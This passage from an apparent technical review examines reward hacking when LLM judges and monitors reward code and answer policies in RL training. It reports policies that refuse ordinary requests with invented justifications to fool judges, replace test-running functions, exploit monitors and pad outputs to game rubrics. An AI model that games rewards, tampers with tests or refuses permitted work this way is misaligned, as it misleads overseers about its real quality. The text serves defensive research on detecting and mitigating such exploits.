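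None of these ensemble experiments trained a code model, and the code runs described earlier took their reward from one learned judge at a time. Any estimate of how much an ensemble would help in code training is therefore extrapolated from results on summaries, dialogue and general instructions. One concern is that several judges may all give higher scores to long, heavily commented programs. All six of Moon and colleagues' judges accepted more programs with the "correct code" comment, so an ensemble of those six would have rewarded the comment under any of the three formulas.

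### Keeping a panel out of the reward

*Judging the Judges* (2026) also uses several LLM judges as the training signal, and contrasts this with a study that uses several judges only for evaluation. That study, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical and science questions. Each question had its own rubric of weighted criteria, which a judge marked as met or not met. One run in each field used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and another used the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B.

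A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers with the same rubrics but never supplied a reward. The three models come from different companies, and the paper calls the panel cross-family, but it wasn't fully separate from the training judges because OpenAI made both of them as well as GPT-5.4.

The researchers compared checkpoints 25 steps apart and looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. They defined

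exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel judges reject / weight of all new credits

If the training judge newly credits 100 equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects 65 of them, the rate is 65%.

| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39% rising to 65% | 63% rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

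The trend in the exploitation rate matters more than its level, because a judge that makes random mistakes will newly credit some criteria by chance at every checkpoint, even if the policy exploits nothing. The rate can also rise because real improvements become rarer, so that mistakes make up most of the newly credited criteria. It is therefore best read together with the training reward and the panel's reward. With GPT-4o-mini, the training reward kept rising while the panel's reward levelled off. In the medical run, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450.

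The same pattern appeared on HealthBench, a separate benchmark, with GPT-4.1 as the grader. The score of the policy trained on GPT-4o-mini rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The policy trained on GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.319 and stayed close to it. The exploitation rate rose by a similar amount, about 25 points, in medical runs with 14- and 32-billion-parameter policies and the weaker judge. Each configuration had only one training run, so the study doesn't measure how much the results vary by chance.

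The training judges made three kinds of mistakes. They gave full credit for meeting part of a criterion (36%), counted something the answer only implied (35%), or accepted a related topic in place of the exact claim (29%). GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions. More accurate judges may therefore make the same kinds of errors less often, while an ensemble needs judges whose errors differ. Judges can make the same mistakes with a code rubric. For example, a judge might mark "validates the input and reports a clear error" as met when the program only validates the input.

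Each member of the panel matched the majority of the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria. Against medical and science experts, on different answers, the members scored between 79 and 81 on macro-F1, a measure out of 100 that gives passes and fails equal weight. Those scores are much lower, but the two measures aren't directly comparable. The panel's unanimous verdict scored 80.5 on medical answers and 80.3 on science, compared with 80.2 and 80.1 for GPT-OSS-120B alone. Requiring three judges to agree therefore gave almost no advantage over one good judge on macro-F1, as one would expect if the judges shared many errors.

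The researchers also tested a signal that needs no second judge during training. They showed the policy the rubric, sampled answers, and measured how much less probable those answers became without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria unprompted. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's reward peaked, while the training judge's reward peaked at or near the end of training. The signal could help a developer who can't afford a panel, but it measures only how well the policy has absorbed the rubric, so it can't detect a fault in the rubric.

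### When the rubric is the problem

Mahmoud and colleagues separate two causes of a false gain. In verifier failure, the judge credits an answer for criteria it doesn't meet. In rubric-design failure, the judge applies the rubric correctly, but the rubric omits something important. Better judges can fix only verifier failure.

To look for omissions, the researchers had the same three panel judges compare answers from the medical policy trained on GPT-OSS-120B with answers from its starting model, once with the rubric and once without it. The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they didn't. Since the judges were the same, the reversal came from what they had been asked to grade.

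The table shows the trained policy's change in score without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Change |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall | −1.02 |

A plausible reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only about 9% rewarded the absence of errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria it met fell slightly. The average answer grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. This evidence is correlational, because the researchers didn't retrain with a more balanced rubric.

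The comparison without the rubric also favored certain qualities, because its prompt included a question about conciseness and an instruction to score a long answer with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. The 78.4% shows that the rubric missed qualities named in that prompt. It does not measure how often people would prefer the starting model, since no human raters compared the two policies.

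A stronger training judge still cut the overall decline from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. But the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) concludes from these results that a better verifier doesn't repair a badly specified rubric. Code rubrics can have the same imbalance, because it is easier to list docstrings, type hints and error handling than all the ways a program can be needlessly complicated. Three judges that use such a rubric may all rate a bloated program as an improvement.

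### Exploits that also mislead other judges

A held-out judge is useful only if an exploit that works on the training judge fails on it. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found an exploit that worked on both. They used GPT-OSS-120B as the gold judge and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its 0–9 scores for answers to general instructions. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others first wrote out their reasoning, which they had learned to do from the gold judge's own reasoning. The researchers then used each judge to train policies with GRPO and had the gold judge score the results.

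Policies trained on the non-reasoning judges overoptimised at every judge size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, though larger judges delayed the fall in the gold judge's score. Adding a KL penalty didn't prevent the overoptimisation.

Policies trained on the reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters seemed to do much better, because their scores from the gold judge kept rising too. When the researchers read 100 outputs from one of these policies, they found it had learned to mislead both judges. It refused ordinary requests for invented reasons and added a claim that the refusal was justified. The researchers rewrote the gold judge's prompt several times to target this behaviour, but the judge still gave the outputs high scores.

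The exploit also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 compares pairs of answers, this 8-billion-parameter Llama policy scored 89.6% against Gemini 2.0 Flash. A version trained on a judge that compared pairs scored 90.8%, and 86.2% on the benchmark's harder prompts, which include software engineering problems. OpenAI's much stronger o3 scored 86.8% on those harder prompts. Someone who saw only these scores would have concluded the training was a great success.

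The high gold scores depended on the training judge having learned from the gold judge's reasoning. When the researchers trained reasoning judges without it, gold scores fell in the usual way. Policies that started from two Qwen models also scored lower on Arena-Hard than the Llama policy. GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS-120B both come from OpenAI. The benchmark offers Gemini 2.5 as an alternative judge, but Liu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 because its results are easier to reproduce. The experiment therefore shows that an exploit can carry over to a judge outside the training run, but not that it would mislead judges from every company.

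It also shows that agreement on ordinary outputs is a poor guide to what happens in training. A 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge with rubrics from the gold judge scored 89.7 out of 100 for agreement with it, slightly above the best reasoning judge's 89.3. Policies trained on the non-reasoning judge still showed severe overoptimisation.

Agreement between judges becomes weaker evidence that a program is correct as training goes on. For example, if three judges each independently accept 10% of wrong programs, all three accept only 0.1% of them. Now suppose that one kind of misleading comment makes all three accept any program. If 1% of the policy's wrong programs contain it before training, the judges unanimously accept about 1.1% of the wrong programs. If training raises the comment's frequency to 80%, they unanimously accept about 80%, although the judges haven't changed.

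### Choosing a panel and reading its disagreement

A panel member is useful if it makes different mistakes from the training judge, even if it is somewhat less accurate. Suppose the training judge has an error variance of 1 and the developer averages its score with one other judge's. If the second judge is equally accurate and its errors have a correlation of 0.9 with the first's, the average has an error variance of 0.95. If the second judge has 50% more error variance but a correlation of only 0.2, the average has an error variance of about 0.75. Different mistakes also matter for a judge used only to check results, because a judge with the same errors as the training judge would rarely flag that judge's mistakes.

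To choose a panel, the developer can follow these steps:

1. Take candidates from different companies and base models than the training judge, and exclude any that learned from its outputs or share a teacher with it.
2. Run the single-feature edit tests on every candidate, and count how often it and the training judge accept the same wrong programs.
3. Check each candidate against test results or human verdicts on difficult cases. *Checking the Checkers* cites a comparison of 18 judges on disputed rubric items in which balanced accuracy ranged from 56% to 85%.
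4. Have at least one panel judge grade without the training rubric, using a prompt that also asks about faults and unnecessary code.
5. Keep the panel out of the reward, the selection of samples and the tuning of the training judge's prompt.

Before training, the whole panel scores the starting model's programs as a baseline. At each later check, the developer compares the change in each other judge's score with the change in the training judge's score on the same programs. Mahmoud and colleagues did this on 300 prompts every 25 steps, which is far less work than having the panel score every training sample.

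| Change since the start of training | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Training judge rises, panel with the same rubric stays flat or falls | The training judge misapplies the rubric | Read the newly credited programs and look for a shared feature |
| Both rise with the rubric, but scores without it fall | The rubric omits something | Find which quality fell and revise the rubric |
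| Panel judges increasingly disagree with one another | The programs have moved into territory where some judges are unreliable | Have people review the programs with the widest spread of scores |
| All the judges rise | A real gain or an error they share | Run held-out tests, and use blind human review for other qualities |

When the judges disagree about a gain, the developer should investigate before rejecting it, since the panel can also be wrong. Even unanimous agreement is not enough to accept a gain, especially late in a run. If the reward was for correctness and every judge's score rises while held-out tests stay flat, the developer should reject the gain, because the tests don't share the judges' biases.

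## Designing the reward and deciding when to stop

Once a developer knows which features a judge overrates, the most direct remedy is to hide them from the judge. For a judge of correctness, the developer can supply a copy of each program without those features, leaving the policy's output unchanged. The copy should also leave out any text around the program. Zhao and colleagues list a long self-justifying note, attached to one of two identical programs, as one cue that might sway a judge.

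### What the judge sees

Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, built a suitable tool for Python while studying whether language models recognise their own code. It removes comments, docstrings and type hints, gives local variables and parameters neutral names, and prints the result in a standard format. For example, it would turn this function

```python
def total_price(items: list[float]) -> float:
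    """Robust, fully tested price calculator."""
    running_total = 0.0  # handles every edge case
    for price in items:
        running_total += price
    return running_total
```

into this one:

```python
def total_price(v_0):
    v_1 = 0.0
    for v_2 in v_0:
        v_1 += v_2
    return v_1
```

This treatment did not change the pass rate on the benchmark's tests. Two earlier versions of the tool had bugs, one of which broke imports inside functions, so anyone writing a similar tool should rerun the tests on its output.

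Stripping the programs removed most of the models' ability to tell whose code they were reading. Of 12 results that the researchers remeasured on stripped programs, ten fell to chance, and the other two followed a difference in length that the tool had not removed. Claude Haiku 4.5 had favoured its own programs when choosing the better of two without knowing who wrote them, and this preference disappeared. The study did not test whether stripping makes a judge of correctness more accurate.

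Some proxy features survive stripping because the tool keeps unused functions, the names of top-level functions and the text inside strings. A claim of correctness written as an error message, for example, would still reach the judge. The neutral names may also affect the judge, since random variable names shifted verdicts in Moon and colleagues' tests. The developer therefore needs to measure the judge's accuracy again on stripped programs.

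Stripping is the wrong choice when the goal is readability. It replaces both `running_total` and `x` with a name like `v_1`, and it removes comments whether they explain a difficult step or repeat the obvious. The judge can still grade the code's structure, but little else that a colleague would notice. A developer who wants both correctness and readability can use separate calls to grade the stripped program for correctness and the original for readability.

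The second call is still subject to all the biases of a judge that reads comments. With the first call, comments may become useless or disappear during training if nothing else rewards good ones.

### When the judge's score counts

If the tasks have tests, the developer has to combine the test results with the judge's score. Suppose passing the tests is worth 5 points and the judge gives between 0 and 10. The additive reward is the sum of the two. The conditional reward is the same sum if the program passes and 0 if it fails. The four programs below are invented.

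| Program | Tests | Judge's score | Additive reward | Conditional reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polished and correct | Pass | 9 | 14 | 14 |
| Plain and correct | Pass | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| Polished and wrong | Fail | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Plain and wrong | Fail | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The additive reward ranks the polished wrong program above the plain correct one. If the four programs form a GRPO group, the polished wrong program gets an advantage of +0.18 and the plain correct one gets −0.06, so the update makes the wrong program more likely and the correct one slightly less likely. With the conditional reward, the wrong program's advantage is −0.93 and the correct one's is +0.42.

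Making the tests worth more than 10 points would also put every correct program above every wrong one. But if the policy never solves a problem, all the programs in the problem's group fail, the judge's score alone ranks them, and the policy learns to write failing programs that the judge scores higher. The conditional reward gives every program in such a group 0, so the group has no effect on the policy.

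That protection prevents the policy from learning from the ranking of failed programs, which Zhu and colleagues credit for part of CodeScaler's success. The conditional reward also depends on how good the tests are, since a wrong program that passes a weak test suite still receives the judge's points.

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior-GRPO*, tested a conditional reward on code. Their judge was a 7-billion-parameter reward model that graded the reasoning a policy writes before its program. They trained it on pairs of reasoning texts, made by asking a language model to improve or damage an original. The reward for each answer was

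R = F + T + T × S

F is 1 if the answer has the required format, T is 1 if the program passes every test, and S is the reasoning score, from 0 to 1. When T is 0, the last term is also 0.

The policy was Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, trained on the DeepCoder problems with eight answers per problem. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. The average covers nine scores, some of which are not in the table.

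| Benchmark | Starting model | Tests and format only | With conditional reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 88.4 | 85.9 | 86.6 |
| MBPP | 83.5 | 86.7 | 87.0 |
| LiveCodeBench, easy | 56.1 | 58.5 | 68.3 |
| LiveCodeBench, medium | 3.8 | 15.1 | 20.8 |
| LiveCodeBench, hard | 6.9 | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| BigCodeBench, full | 41.0 | 52.0 | 54.0 |
| Average | 50.4 | 54.9 | 57.4 |

The reasoning score added 2.5 points to the average, mostly from easy and medium LiveCodeBench problems. The paper reports this as a 4.5% improvement over the 54.9. It gives one result per method, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

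Fan and colleagues also tried a looser condition, multiplying S by the share of tests passed. A program that passed 80% of its tests kept 80% of its reasoning score. This version did consistently worse on LiveCodeBench over the first 500 steps. They conclude that the policy exploited the scores it earned for wrong programs, but noise in those scores could have had the same effect. The experiment supports a strict condition over a loose one, but it doesn't show how much worse plain addition would have been, because they didn't report a run with it.

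The condition offers no protection among programs that all pass. Fan and colleagues see a benefit in the reasoning score still separating these programs, since GRPO could learn nothing from the tests alone. But GRPO's rescaling can turn a tiny gap in those scores into a large advantage, as in the earlier docstring example. A variant called Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so a small gap has only a small effect.

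Masud and colleagues recommend this kind of filter for tasks where the programs can run. For code completion and security repair, they advise putting the available signals on a common scale and adding them. When there are no tests, a developer can apply a mechanical gate, such as CodeScaler's syntax check or ReLook's zero reward for pages that don't render.

### Slowing the policy down

The reward will still contain errors, so the next decision is how far to optimise it. The usual restraint is a KL penalty, which replaces the judge's score J with

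J − β × KL

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Its weakness is that KL divergence measures how much the policy has changed, regardless of whether the change is useful.

If a fraction p of the starting model's outputs have some feature, and the policy changes only by always producing it, the divergence from the starting model is −log p. Suppose half the starting model's programs for a task have docstrings. Always including one adds log 2, or about 0.7 nats, of divergence. If the starting model solves the task once in 20 attempts, solving it every time adds at least log 20, or about 3.0 nats. The penalty is therefore over four times as large for the real improvement as for the docstrings.

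If a model writes docstrings half the time and the judge gives an extra point for one, always including one raises the average score by half a point. This gain outweighs the KL penalty whenever the penalty coefficient β is below about 0.72. Proxy features are often things the model already does, so doing them more often adds little KL penalty. This may be one reason the penalty failed to prevent overoptimisation in Liu and colleagues' runs.

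Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) note in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the penalty also slows training and that some recent projects have dropped it for rule-based rewards. Fan and colleagues dropped it too. Dropping it is riskier when a learned judge can reward wrong answers.

Early stopping limits the damage without needing a value for β. The developer saves a checkpoint at regular intervals, measures quality on held-out problems, and ends the run when several checks in a row fail to beat the best result. The developer can't use the judge's score for this, because it may keep rising throughout the run.

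*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) gives an example from code, although the reward came from the model's confidence in its own answers rather than from a judge. With a reward based on test results, accuracy on LiveCodeBench reached 15.4% at step 100. With the confidence reward, accuracy had fallen to 9.3% by step 200. Models trained on this kind of reward also learned to cut their outputs short, so a sudden drop in length deserves as much attention as a rise.

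### Refreshing the judge

Stopping early preserves the best policy so far, but it doesn't fix the judge. *hacktrace* (2026), a study of monitors for code generation, describes the underlying problem as a feedback loop, in which optimisation changes the behaviour that the monitor has to detect. A judge that was accurate on the starting model's programs may therefore need new examples. One way to provide them is as follows:

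1. Pause the run and sample programs from the current policy.
2. Label them with tests, or with human verdicts for qualities that tests don't measure.
3. Select wrong programs that the judge scored highly and correct ones that it scored low, along with a random sample.
4. Add these to the judge's original training data and retrain it. For an LLM judge, revise the rubric or add labelled examples to the prompt.
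5. Repeat the edit tests, then score a fixed set of programs with the old and new versions.

The random sample in the third step keeps the judge from learning only about its past mistakes. A retrained reward model may use a different scale, so without the fixed set in the last step, a jump in the reward curve could look like progress by the policy. The labelled programs are now training data, so the developer needs other problems to check the results.

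Gao and colleagues predicted mathematically that refreshing the judge would help, but did not test it. CodeScaler was trained on a policy's attempts only before the main runs began. Ackermann and colleagues describe repeated updates as an established solution that can be costly. Most of the cost comes from labeling. If tests can supply the labels, each refresh needs little human work, but the developer could then use the same tests in the reward.

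### Avoiding sharp peaks in the score

Ackermann and colleagues propose keeping the judge and changing how the policy climbs its score. They argue that an exploit is often a sharp peak, where some odd piece of formatting earns a high score and a slightly different output loses it. Their method, gradient regularisation, makes the policy maximise

average score − γ × ‖g‖²

where g is the gradient, which shows how the average score changes with each of the policy's weights, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty steers the policy towards broad, flat regions where small changes to its weights hardly affect the score. Each update takes four steps:

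1. Compute g from a batch of scored outputs.
2. Move the weights a small distance along g and compute the gradient again, using the same outputs.
3. Subtract the first gradient from the second and divide by the step size. The result shows which direction makes the gradient steeper.
4. Update the original weights along g, minus a multiple of that direction.

The second gradient adds little computing time. In one set of experiments, an update took 150 milliseconds instead of 60, while generating the outputs took 7.4 seconds.

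The researchers trained two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In one set of runs, a rule checked each answer. In the other, a 1.5-billion-parameter LLM judge graded each answer from 1 to 5, using the correct answer as a reference. The table shows the percentage of test problems each model answered correctly after training.

| Training | 0.5B model, judge | 1.5B model, judge | 0.5B model, rule | 1.5B model, rule |
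|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No restraint | 20.7 | 1.9 | 52.1 | 72.9 |
| KL penalty | 24.2 | 55.5 | 44.2 | 72.4 |
| Gradient regularisation | 41.0 | 67.8 | 56.2 | 75.7 |

Training on the judge without any restraint almost destroyed the larger model's ability to answer the problems. In the smaller model's run, the judge's score rose sharply while accuracy peaked early and then collapsed. The policy had begun to fill its answers with extra brackets and invented HTML tags. A rising score with falling accuracy is the defining pattern of overoptimisation, and it occurred even though the judge's prompt included the correct answer.

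The KL penalty prevented the larger model's collapse, but it lowered the smaller model's score by about 8 points when a reliable rule supplied the reward. Gradient regularisation did best in every column, but even with it, the judge was still a worse source of reward than the rule.

None of these experiments used code, and the models were small. The theory behind gradient regularisation also assumes continuous outputs, but text is discrete. Ackermann and colleagues warn that the method could favour a flat region where the judge is consistently wrong. A code judge that gives a modest bonus to almost any docstring might create such a region, so the method may work better against strange formatting than against a judge's steady preferences.

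A developer can also log the size of the gradient during training and treat a rise as a warning of exploitation. In the unrestrained run, the gradient grew as exploitation began. This check could miss exploitation in a flat region, where the gradient is small.

### Penalising or discarding suspected exploits

Some developers add a monitor, a second model that looks for exploitation during training. They can subtract points from the programs it flags, or screen those programs out so they don't affect the update. A 2025 benchmark compared penalties with screening on a coding task with a deliberate flaw. The policy, Qwen3-4B, wrote programs to solve contest problems, but a program could replace the function that ran the tests. This is test tampering rather than exploitation of a learned judge, but it is useful for research because researchers know which programs actually exploited the flaw.

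Without a monitor, models learned to tamper in every run, usually within 80 to 100 steps, and after training they tampered in about 79% of their answers. With a monitor that had perfect labels, tampering stayed near 0% with penalties and reached 0.9% with screening. Both methods produced models that were slightly better at programming than models trained without the flaw.

The researchers then flipped some of the labels at random to imitate monitors that were 90% and 70% accurate. Penalties suppressed tampering better than screening did, but they harmed coding ability more because they punished honest programs that the monitor had flagged by mistake. Across all monitors tested, policies trained with screening solved 2.3 percentage points more problems than those trained with penalties at the same monitor accuracy (95% interval 0.3 to 4.3).

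A penalty can be too small even when the monitor is good. In this benchmark, a program earned 3 points for passing and 0.5 for its format, and the penalty was 3. A monitor that caught 90% of tampering left an average reward of

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

An honest wrong answer received only 0.5, so on problems the policy couldn't solve, tampering still had a higher average reward. A penalty of 4 would have lowered that average to −0.1. In general, the penalty has to exceed the 3 points that tampering can gain divided by the share of tampering that the monitor catches, which is about 3.3 at 90% and 4.3 at 70%. But a larger penalty also takes more reward from each honest program that the monitor flags.

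Screening failed when the monitor discarded most of a batch, because the few tampering programs it missed then made up much of what remained and had a large effect on the update. With an LLM judge as the monitor, the model learned to tamper in two of three screened runs. Penalties from the same judge gave some protection because it still flagged most of the tampering, even though its accuracy fell to about 50% during training.

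Results varied so much between seeds that averages were misleading. Most runs either avoided tampering or ended with it in 40% to 60% of answers. With penalties from the 90% accurate monitor, the average tampering rate was 15%, but this came from one bad run out of three. A developer who ran only one seed could have judged the method a success or a failure, depending on the seed.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) followed up with ten seeds per setting and found less hopeful results. Penalties from realistic monitors failed to prevent tampering in most runs. Simulated monitors with random errors did better, although their accuracy was similar or lower. Some policies learned to exploit the monitor, and judges not used in training also became less accurate.

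A monitor's accuracy before training was therefore a poor predictor of how well it would work. This fits the earlier distinction between random and systematic errors. Wong and colleagues also found that policies tampered less often when the training problems were easier, probably because honest attempts earned more reward. Including problems that the policy can already sometimes solve is a precaution that doesn't require a monitor.

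### Choosing a checkpoint

The following table is invented. It describes a training run in which a judge rewarded correctness, with checks on one program for each of 500 held-out problems. The training judge and the held-out judge both score from 0 to 10 and come from different companies.

| Step | Training judge | Held-out judge | Held-out pass rate | Parse rate | Median length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
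| 0 | 5.8 | 5.6 | 41.0% | 99.2% | 24 lines |
| 100 | 6.7 | 6.3 | 46.0% | 99.4% | 26 lines |
| 200 | 7.4 | 6.8 | 49.2% | 99.4% | 29 lines |
| 300 | 8.1 | 7.0 | 48.8% | 99.2% | 41 lines |
| 400 | 8.7 | 7.1 | 45.6% | 98.8% | 63 lines |

The developer should keep the checkpoint from step 200, because its programs have a pass rate 3.6 points higher than those from step 400. Both judges give their highest scores to step 400, so someone without tests would probably have chosen that checkpoint.

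To check whether chance could explain the fall, the developer compares the results for each problem at the two steps. Suppose the model solves 39 problems at step 200 but not at step 400, and 21 at step 400 but not at step 200. The 95% interval for the change is then about −6.6 to −0.6 points, so a real decline is likely. The parse rate has barely moved, so broken syntax explains little of the decline.

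The choice between steps 200 and 300 is closer. Their pass rates differ by two problems, which could easily be due to chance. But the programs at step 300 are about 40% longer, and the training judge's score rose by 0.7 points while the held-out judge's rose by 0.2. The extra length brings no measured benefit, so the earlier checkpoint is the safer choice. If the developer had also wanted readable code, a blind comparison of programs that pass at both steps could have changed the decision.

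Before accepting step 200, the developer should read several groups of programs:

- **Passing programs from step 200.** Some may have hard-coded answers or otherwise taken advantage of weak tests.
- **Wrong programs from step 300 with high training scores.** A feature that many of them share is a candidate proxy. Those that the held-out judge scored much lower are a good place to start.
- **The 39 programs that stopped passing by step 400.** The developer can compare each with its version from step 200 to see what the extra lines do.

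The length may come from comments or unnecessary code. To check whether comments are responsible, the developer can strip them from the programs at steps 200 and 400 and have the training judge score the programs again. If most of the judge's preference for step 400 disappears, the comments were raising the reward. If the preference remains, the developer can next check for unused functions and needless layers of structure.

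The chosen checkpoint then needs one final test on problems that weren't used to choose it. To continue training, the developer can update the judge and restart the run from step 200. The programs from steps 300 and 400 are useful for updating the judge because they contain the mistakes it rewarded and already have labels from the tests.
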